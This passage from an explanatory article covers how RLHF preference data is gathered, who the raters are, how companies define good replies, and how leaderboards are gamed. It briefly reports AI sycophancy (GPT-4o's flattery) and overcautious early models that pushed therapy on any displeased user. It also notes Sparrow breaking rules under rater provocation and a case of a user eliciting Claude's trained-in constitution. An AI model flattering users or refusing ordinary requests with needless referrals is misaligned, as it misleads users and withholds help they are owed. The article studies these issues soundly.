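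An early choice therefore affects which replies workers can choose between later. If a worker picks Reply A, the next request might be for a second sentence to go with the line about the Moon. Both new replies may then build on the myth, and the worker may reasonably pick the one that continues it more gracefully.

The workers judged replies to their own messages. Lambert credits John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, with asking whether a different person should do the judging, to avoid sycophancy. A worker who has just claimed that the Wall is visible from the Moon may dislike a reply that corrects the claim. But another person can't easily take over in the middle of a live conversation, and may not know what the user wanted. InstructGPT's contractors faced this second problem, since they mostly judged replies to requests from customers they had never met.

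To collect data on harmful replies, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful reply each time. The conversations became more harmful as they went on, so the data contained few examples of a good reply late in a harmful conversation. The models learned what to avoid but not how to respond thoughtfully. Some early versions recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

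The team also collected data repeatedly, because a reward model is least reliable for replies better than those it was trained on. After the initial comparisons, they used a reward model to select the best reply from a set of usually 16, and showed workers two replies selected this way. This round added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness. They then put RLHF models in the chat window and retrained them about once a week for five weeks, which added 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

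To test whether the newer data helped, researchers trained one policy on only the initial comparisons and another on the same number drawn evenly from all the rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But their choices became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model matched workers' choices 74% of the time on the initial data, 70% on the best-of-N data and 67% on the data from RLHF models.

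### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice. InstructGPT's contractors did note whether replies invented facts or ignored instructions, but the reward model's loss uses only the ranking, so the model has to learn the reasons from patterns across many choices. If accurate replies in the data also tend to sound confident, the model may score replies higher for sounding confident.

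The strength of a preference is usually lost too. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how much they preferred a reply, and dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences. They gave all the others equal weight, so preferring a somewhat clearer reply counted as much as preferring one that avoided a dangerous mistake. A comparison also doesn't show whether either reply was good, because one still wins even if both repeat the myth about the Great Wall.

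Disagreement between raters is hard to detect when only one person judges each pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues used one contractor per comparison for most of InstructGPT's data. The reward model can still learn from similar prompts that people are divided, but the division appears only as a small gap between the replies' scores. That gap could come from people who barely care which reply they get, or from two groups with strong and opposite views.

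Finally, the rater chooses before the reply has had any consequences. InstructGPT's raters couldn't see where a reply would be used, and the researchers stopped asking them to label replies as "potentially harmful" because doing so required too much guesswork. During reinforcement learning, each episode ended as soon as the policy had replied and received its score. If someone in the audience later corrects the speaker about the Great Wall, the reward for Reply A stays the same.

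### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have several other ways to produce a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and with rubrics alongside RLHF. A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. Raters don't have to judge which answer looks right, but developers still have to decide what to reward. The paper notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi.

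Automatic checks can also produce comparisons, without a rater having to read the replies. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A developer can ask a model for the poem with and without that condition, then label the poem that meets the condition as the better reply.

Most conversation has no such check, and here developers can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model applies to each reply. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to grade essays and give feedback, defines the reward as

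r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Each criterion j has a weight w_j, and c_j is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An invented rubric for the Great Wall request might give 3 points for correcting the myth, 2 for a line that suits a talk and 1 for a friendly tone. Reply B would score 1 and Reply A 0.5. Without the first criterion, they would tie. Unlike a comparison, a rubric shows why a reply got its score, but someone has to think of the right criteria, and the model applying them has to judge correctly whether the reply meets each one.

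*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained its judge on *AI feedback*. Several leading models scored the same replies against a rubric, and a smaller judge learned from the median score for each criterion. Taking the median reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it won't help much if most of the models make the same mistake.

Researchers can also use human choices to write the rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which works with models that handle images as well as text, starts from pairs with a recorded preference. A model proposes five rubrics for each pair by default, and the researchers check whether each one supports the recorded choice. This makes the reasons explicit, but it can carry over the raters' errors. If the rater preferred Reply A, a rubric that mainly rewarded correcting the myth would fail the check. *C2* (2026) trains its judge to recognise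 misleading rubrics and ignore them, but that judge also learns from which reply was preferred.

Developers still use comparisons to test finished systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's model, compares two ways of giving the model access to search. On 196 easy factual questions, letting the model act as an agent won 110 times, supplying it with retrieved text won 43 times, and the two tied 43 times.

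According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies that build chatbots knows how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Teams new to RLHF often skip human data because of the cost and effort, and use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead.

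## Who supplies the judgements?

The people who compare replies range from small teams that a company tests and trains to any user who presses a feedback button in a chat window. Companies rarely publish much about them. Two of the more detailed accounts are from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic described the people who compared replies for their early preference-trained models.

### Small screened teams

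OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice harmful replies, so they tested candidates by having them flag text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, rank several replies to the same prompt, and write their own replies to delicate requests. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive text. OpenAI used this list as a partial substitute for choosing contractors by demographic group, which it couldn't legally do.

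The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, though they didn't apply these cutoffs strictly. A test like this favours careful people, but a careful candidate who disagreed with OpenAI about what makes a good reply would have scored badly on the rankings.

The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with it, and they answered questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 people who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. People who disliked the job may have been less likely to respond.

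The contractors generally skipped prompts that called for expertise they lacked, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in other languages. Skipping prompts avoids some bad judgements but presumably leaves the reward model with less data on specialised questions.

### Crowdworkers

Most of Anthropic's comparisons came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers with MTurk's "master" qualification and let them start without a test. About 20 people soon accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those who wrote well on varied subjects, expecting that good writers would also judge replies well. They then added freelancers from Upwork, for a group of around 30, about half from each site. The MTurk workers still produced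 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

The sites' pay structures partly explain the difference in output. Upwork workers could earn an hourly rate, while MTurk workers earned a fixed amount per task, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. Anthropic aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. It raised the MTurk rate when a slower model made the task longer, and often paid bonuses to workers who ran into technical problems.

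Workers paid by the task have little reason to look anything up. Bai and colleagues asked for honest replies but didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though testing a link takes a few seconds, less time than finding out whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

The surveys that the two companies sent to their raters give a rough comparison:

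| | Ouyang and colleagues: contractors (19 people) | Bai and colleagues: regular group (28 people) | Bai and colleagues: other MTurk workers (115 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

The two teams that did most of the work were more educated than the wider pool of MTurk workers, and almost nobody on either team was over 55. The 115 other MTurk workers were all in the United States, but only one was Hispanic or Latino.

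Preference rating is a different job from labelling toxic text for safety filters, the work described in the 2023 press reports about workers in Kenya. Labellers mark passages with categories such as violent or sexual, and their labels train a program that detects such text. Preference raters compare two replies, and their choices train a reward model. But they may also have to read disturbing material. Anthropic's workers spent part of their time provoking the model into harmful replies. Bai and colleagues warned them that the results might upset them, and often invited them to switch to ordinary requests.

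### Vendors and specialists

Companies now buy much of their preference data from firms such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the raters. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000, though raters' pay can't be worked out from that figure. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

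Vendors can't organise enough raters to meet demand, so they give priority to large or prestigious customers. Buyers have to book work on mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Lambert also says that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action. He expects that developers never use millions of dollars' worth of the data they buy.

Researchers who release a dataset sometimes publish what they paid raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people through a data-labelling platform for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. These raters judged general conversations. A company that needs lawyers, doctors or programmers probably has to pay more, because it is competing with their other work.

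Specialists can catch errors that other raters miss. A doctor may see at once that a reply recommends a dangerous dose, while a crowdworker may notice only that it sounds confident. But even the doctor has to open a cited study to check whether it supports the reply, and may not have time. Expertise also helps less with questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a grieving person should get a religious or a secular reply.

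### Ordinary users

Some judgements come from unpaid users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and lets the user pick the better one, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that some developers may use these choices in training and others only to compare models.

Nobody screens users before they give feedback, but they have an advantage over contractors because they know what they wanted. A programmer can run the code in a reply and see whether it works. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and may have no way to tell whether a fluent answer is right. When ChatGPT offered Lambert two replies, they were so similar in content that choosing between them would have provided little information.

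### How often raters agree

With two replies to choose from, people who picked at random would agree half the time. Published rates for real raters are higher, but well short of 100%:

| Who judged the same replies | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's contractors with each other | 72.6% |
| Unscreened contractors from the same suppliers, with each other | 77.3% |
| OpenAI researchers with each other, on summaries | about 73% |
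| Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers | about 63% |

OpenAI's screening evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement, since the contractors who skipped it agreed with one another slightly more often. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the trained team did. Ouyang and colleagues took this as evidence that the model hadn't merely fitted the tastes of the raters who helped train it. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the test doesn't show what other kinds of people would have preferred.

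The Anthropic figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually difficult. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is plausible even though the model learned from the crowdworkers, because training on many people's choices averages out some individual mistakes.

An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree, and neither does a small gap between two replies' scores. Agreement of 73% could mean that raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair, possibly because a consistent minority has different values. It could also mean that they all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, in which case the disagreement is only noise.

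Agreement is also a poor way to grade individual raters. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review each other's conversations and found that people who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. A company that dismissed raters with low scores might lose the people asking the most useful questions.

### What happens to minority views

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the reply to draw on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. The reward model is usually given only the prompt and the reply, so it learns one score for each reply, whoever is asking. If 70% of raters prefer the secular reply, its score under the Bradley–Terry model is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

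A small β magnifies the majority's lead, as it did in the Great Wall example. If the starting model writes each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the religious reply about once in 4,800 times. So a view held by nearly a third of the raters can almost disappear from the chatbot's replies. The reward model can do better if the prompt contains a clue, such as a mention of the user's church, but many prompts contain none.

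The outcome also depends on which replies the raters see. Suppose 45% of raters like the secular reply best, 35% the religious one and 20% a balanced one, and that the first two groups both rank the balanced reply second. The balanced reply then beats the secular one by 55% to 45% and the religious one by 65% to 35%. Training on these comparisons would favour the balanced reply, which only 20% of raters like best but none like least. This may be a good compromise, but raters can only choose the balanced reply if the model produces one.

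Raters who do more comparisons usually have more influence on the result. Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers each supplied about 4% of the data on average, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a reply would affect that group disproportionately. Developers would then need to know which raters belong to the group, and someone would have to decide when their judgements should count for more.

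### Different raters choose different models

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues studied how much it matters who does the rating. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes on average. In the United States and Britain, they tried to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating.

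Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Some conversations were about anything the participant liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models were told to keep replies within 50 words to limit the effect of length on the ratings.

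The models' rankings changed with the group of raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation reflects the different subjects people raised, and samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. But preferences also differed when people asked the same thing. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked, in effect, "Does God exist?", and the two groups liked different replies.

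Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American sample, found the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample and subgroups within it rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100.

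The models chosen by groups of 100 white people had higher average ratings across the American sample than those chosen by representative groups, but lower ratings among people who weren't white. An overall average can therefore improve while a minority does worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when shown with three others.

All PRISM participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset of values in different countries, criticises PRISM as heavily Western and too small to train country-specific versions of a model.

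### Whose opinions the models express

A chatbot's own answers might also show whose views went into it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared it with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of similarity was

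similarity = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of possible answers, excluding refusals. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four answers from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in a group picks "A great deal". A model that always picks the next answer, "A fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while one that always picks "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

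These are the scores of a base model and a model trained with reinforcement learning, both from OpenAI:

| Political group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

In this work, the trained model was further from every political group than the base model was, and the distance grew least for liberals. People often cite the result less exactly, as showing that human feedback moves models towards liberal views. One reason the distance grew is that the trained model often put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that unanimous. A low β could concentrate probability in this way, as in the grief example.

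The groups whose views the tuned models matched most closely also tended to be educated and wealthy. The raters' own education is an uncertain explanation. Most raters at both OpenAI and Anthropic were graduates, but many of OpenAI's contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi and had no obvious reason to share the views of American liberals. OpenAI's instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts also influenced the training. OpenAI had started its early customer waitlist with its own employees, which tilted the list towards people they knew. Some gaps also appeared before preference training. All nine models, including the base models, poorly matched the views of Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

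Santurkar and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as a member of a particular group. This usually brought the answers a little closer to the group's, but didn't remove the gaps. The models' answers were also politically inconsistent, with generally liberal models giving conservative answers on religion.

### The replies that raters never see

Zhang and colleagues provide newer evidence that points to a cause other than the choice of raters. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice. Three replies differed in values, and the fourth was the standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious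 to secular, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual freedom ("self-expression").

People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, and in English nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales. Some of the spread among people must be noise, because each person's scores came from only about 14 relevant choices, but the models' clustering on one side is still striking. The clustering was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way.

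This affects preference data because raters usually compare replies from several runs of a model. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the replies in a set of four leaned towards traditional values, or towards survival values. Even a representative group of raters would then be limited to the replies the model wrote, as Anthropic's first raters were limited to those from its prompted model.

Zhang and colleagues found a simple partial remedy. They asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", instead of running it four separate times. The share of sets of four with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

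They also tested whether this helps training. A GPT-4o judge chose replies to PRISM prompts according to one set of values, and they trained Llama models on those choices. With replies gathered in the usual way, the trained models matched the chosen values better than the original models in only about half of comparisons, roughly what chance would give. With the more varied replies, the trained models were the better match in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same judge also marked the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies let training shift a model's values, but not that people who hold those values would like the new model.

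The 3,603 paid raters used this method to produce Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Raters received training, and the researchers included attention tests and checked the written explanations that accompany 44% of the choices. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so other researchers can see how opinions differ on a single request. Zhang and colleagues also identified a subset of raters in each country balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, for a total of 2,215 people across all countries.

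## How do companies define a good reply?

Even raters chosen to represent a whole country follow instructions from the company that hires them about what to look for and what to do when two good qualities conflict. Some of what looks like human preference in the data is therefore company policy.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply followed the user's intention, used clear language and didn't ramble. It also answered the question the user meant to ask, even if they had worded it badly. A truthful reply was accurate and didn't mislead. A harmless reply didn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, institutions or the environment.

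OpenAI's definition of truthfulness covered false premises like the one about the Great Wall. Its example was the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" She never did, and OpenAI wanted the reply to refute the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear."

These definitions come from the instructions for the final evaluation, when contractors compared the finished models. For most tasks, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could still choose a slightly less truthful or harmless reply if it was much more helpful and didn't involve a high-stakes subject such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were supposed to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

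For the training data, OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first, but it evaluated InstructGPT by a different order of priorities. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about. Using that order in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they worried it would start refusing innocent ones too. They also thought the right level of caution depended on the application, and left the problem to later work.

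A conscientious rater following the training order could choose Reply A, because the user asked for a line about the Great Wall and A directly provides a vivid one. Under the evaluation order, the rater should easily prefer B, because A repeats a plain falsehood. The same person could make both choices without any change in taste.

The rating form also drew contractors' attention to OpenAI's criteria. Before ranking the replies, contractors gave each one an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, expressed a moral judgement or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. OpenAI revised the instructions during the project, so contractors may have judged similar replies by different standards in different months.

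### Separate scores in Google's LaMDA

Google's researchers asked crowdworkers to score several qualities separately. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of chatbot models with up to 137 billion weights and five main measures of a good reply:

| Measure | What crowdworkers judged | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Whether the reply makes sense and fits what came before | 3 of 5 |
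| Specificity | Whether it responds to this conversation in particular | 3 of 5 |
| Interestingness | Whether it would catch someone's attention or is witty, unexpected or insightful | 3 of 5 |
| Safety | Whether it avoids breaking each of Google's safety objectives | 2 of 3 on every objective |
| Groundedness | Whether known sources support its factual claims | Majority of 3 |

Dull replies can easily score well on sensibleness alone. A simple program that replied "I don't know" to all questions and "Ok" to everything else got 70%. "Me too" is a sensible response to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific, because it would fit countless other conversations. Crowdworkers judged specificity only if a reply was sensible, and interestingness only if it was also specific, so a witty reply that made no sense got no credit for being interesting.

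LaMDA did not use RLHF. Thoppilan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the crowdworkers' labels as well as to write replies, so it also worked as a set of classifiers. When a user sent a message, the model wrote several candidate replies and the software threw out those with a predicted safety below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

score = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

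where each P is the predicted probability that crowdworkers would give the reply that label. The user got the reply with the highest score. This resembles best-of-N, except that the developers chose the ingredients of the score and their weights. The researchers also ran the classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the best 800,000 and fine-tuned the model to imitate them.

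The formula has no term for truth. As an invented example, suppose the classifiers give Reply A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three qualities, and give Reply B 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 because a correction is less fun. Reply A then scores higher, with 4.55 against 4.2.

Google handled factual accuracy in a separate step. Crowdworkers looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found, and the model learned to imitate their searches and edits. In one conversation, LaMDA's draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although Miró had been active for about fifty years before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. After searching, the model replaced this with a claim from a gallery's website about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arranging. Known sources supported 73.2% of the final system's replies that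 made claims about the world.

The groundedness procedure could miss popular myths. If three crowdworkers all said they knew a claim was true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge and didn't require a check. Three people who had grown up hearing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon could have let that claim pass unchecked. Sources can also be wrong, so Thoppilan and colleagues don't equate groundedness with truth.

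The researchers also listed other omissions. Safety labels were pass or fail, so mild offence counted the same as serious danger. Crowdworkers judged replies one at a time and couldn't observe slow effects, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. The researchers didn't measure politeness or social appropriateness, and they wrote the safety objectives with American society in mind. They did try to separate how interesting a reply was from whether it kept the user chatting, which gets harder once a company tracks return visits.

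### Rules and evidence in DeepMind's Sparrow

LaMDA's crowdworkers scored individual qualities of each reply, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole replies. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used both kinds of judgement to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot for answering factual questions. Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, and a prompt containing a sample conversation.

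The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Some rules covered falsehoods that raters might not otherwise penalise, such as a claim by the chatbot to have a body. Raters then did two separate jobs:

- **Preference.** The rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next messages.
- **Rule-breaking.** The rater was given one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then reported whether it had.

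The data from each job trained a separate reward model, one for preference and one that estimated the probability that the conversation broke a given rule. Reinforcement learning used both models, along with automatic rewards for valid and concise replies.

Asking about specific rules made raters' judgements more consistent. When DeepMind had pairs of raters check the same conversations for specific harms, their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.37 when DeepMind asked only whether anything harmful had been said. Specific rules also led raters to test for problems they would otherwise have forgotten, such as financial advice. But in at least 19 of 566 conversations, raters who were looking for harm in general found a kind of harm that none of the rules covered.

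To help raters judge facts, Sparrow could search Google and show a short passage from a web page beside its reply. Raters said whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had often accepted broken links, but Sparrow's raters could read the passage without following a link.

When Sparrow gave evidence in reply to factual questions, raters found the reply both plausible and supported 78% of the time. But a web page that repeats the Great Wall myth would support Reply A. Glaese and colleagues therefore also checked facts against outside sources themselves, though in only 100 conversations per model, where people weren't trying to trick the model. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as true and about 80% as at least mostly true. For the prompted model without search, they rated 44% as true.

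When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Training on preference alone made the model much more popular, but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule model and more hostile conversations reduced the violations while keeping most of the popularity. This is fairly direct evidence that raters can prefer replies that break a company's rules. One likely reason is that many of the people who picked the best reply had never done the rule task, and may have chosen rule-breaking replies without realising it.

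Having separate scores doesn't settle how much each should count. After training, Sparrow drew eight replies, four of them using search results, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

score = σ(p − p̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, each q is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. With 23 rules, an average reply that certainly follows all of them scores 0.5. A reply with a preference score one point above average and only a 10% chance of following one rule, but certain to follow the rest, scores 0.73 × 0.90, or about 0.66. A reply that very likely breaks a rule can therefore score higher than a less preferred one that breaks none, because the formula spreads the effect of one violation across all 23 rules.

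Sparrow did badly on some of the rules that matter most, including those against giving medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was partly because it often found convincing web pages to support such advice. They had also collected less data on these rules, to protect the raters' well-being. Another rule forbade stereotypes, but a rater who sees one conversation at a time can't notice a pattern that only appears across thousands of them, and on some tests reinforcement learning increased the model's reliance on stereotypes.

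### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the *Model Spec*, first released in 2024. Anthropic's is a *constitution* for its Claude models, which it rewrote in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the rewrite as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list of principles.

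Both companies want their models to be honest even when it is socially awkward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. A user can change the tone of a reply just by writing in a certain style, but OpenAI doesn't want facts to "drift based on vibes". Asking for a speech by a character who believes the Great Wall myth would count as an explicit instruction, but just saying "I'm fairly sure" that the myth is true doesn't. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a nearly absolute standard for honesty, but the standard applies to Claude's sincere assertions, so playing a character or arguing an assigned side doesn't count as lying.

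OpenAI and Anthropic word their guidance on white lies slightly differently. OpenAI asks its models to be polite but to avoid white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests. Anthropic rules out all white lies, though Claude may choose what to emphasise and phrase it kindly. If someone shares a weak poem, either company's model should respond tactfully without calling it brilliant.

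The companies largely agree that a chatbot shouldn't flatter its users. When OpenAI expanded its Model Spec in early 2025, The Decoder quoted the document's aim of a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". About two months later, OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for being too flattering, so the written rule didn't prevent the behaviour. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to flatter.

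OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does the user no good. Outsiders can't check this commitment by reading replies, because it concerns the company's own aims. Anthropic instead tells Claude not to seek engagement or reliance for their own sake, and compares the right kind of appeal to that of a friend people return to because the friend is good for them. Both positions allow for a product that people use a lot, so someone still has to decide how much of that use benefits the user.

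### How the documents reach training

OpenAI deliberately leaves its training recipe out of the Model Spec. It describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people, and says the recipe may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It adds that different behaviours need different training techniques.

More is known about Anthropic's approach, partly by accident. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values in late 2025. The text wasn't in the system prompt, so the model had evidently learned it in training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed this. In its announcement of the finished version, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says the document "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". Anthropic also has Claude use the document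 to write training examples and rank replies, a form of AI feedback.

An outsider can't tell from this how a particular sentence in either document affects a model. The companies haven't published the instructions their current raters follow, or said how much a small dishonesty counts against a reply that people like. The documents also don't cover every model. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

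OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always match the Model Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do, and training can lag behind. Training can also teach a model something that contradicts the document, or teach it the right replies for the wrong reasons, which leads to odd behaviour in new situations. For example, a model might learn to correct only the famous myths in its training data.

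*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes test scenarios that OpenAI built to measure the gaps between its Model Spec and its models' behavior. The company reports that its newer models follow the document better than its older ones, but that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by new rules. OpenAI is testing its own models, but because the Model Spec is public, other people can run their own tests.

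### Public votes as a target

Companies also compete for approval from people who have no instructions for judging replies. On LMArena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt and get replies from two anonymous models. Visitors pick the reply they found more helpful, and their votes determine each model's place on a public leaderboard (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). A high place brings developers press coverage and customers.

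LMArena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use for reward models. This is fairer than counting wins because beating a strong opponent counts for more. On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means voters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

Voters may also favour replies that are longer or have more headings, bold text and lists. LMArena adjusts for this by adding these features to the calculation:

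P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + γ · [s(A) − s(B)] )

Here r is a model's score, s measures the style of its reply and γ is the estimated effect of style on votes. If long replies win more often regardless of which model writes them, the calculation assigns that advantage to γ instead of to the models' scores. The adjustment works only for features that are measured, so counting words and headings doesn't correct for charm or flattery. Adjusting for length could also remove some deserved credit, since some replies are longer because they are more complete.

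In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a second-place score on LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to suit human preferences. The gap between the two rankings suggests that a developer can gain a lot of votes by adjusting how a model talks, without improving the released product.

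A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They examined about 2 million of the site's comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before the Llama 4 release. A few large companies could test many versions this way and publish only the best result. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by luck. If luck typically moved a score by 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average.

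Access to the site's data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights received under 30% combined. To measure how much the data helped, they trained a model with increasing amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the site's prompts, when it was trained on none of the site's data. It won 49.9% when 70% of its training data came from the site. They recommended that LMArena publish every score, limit private versions to about three at a time and share comparisons more evenly.

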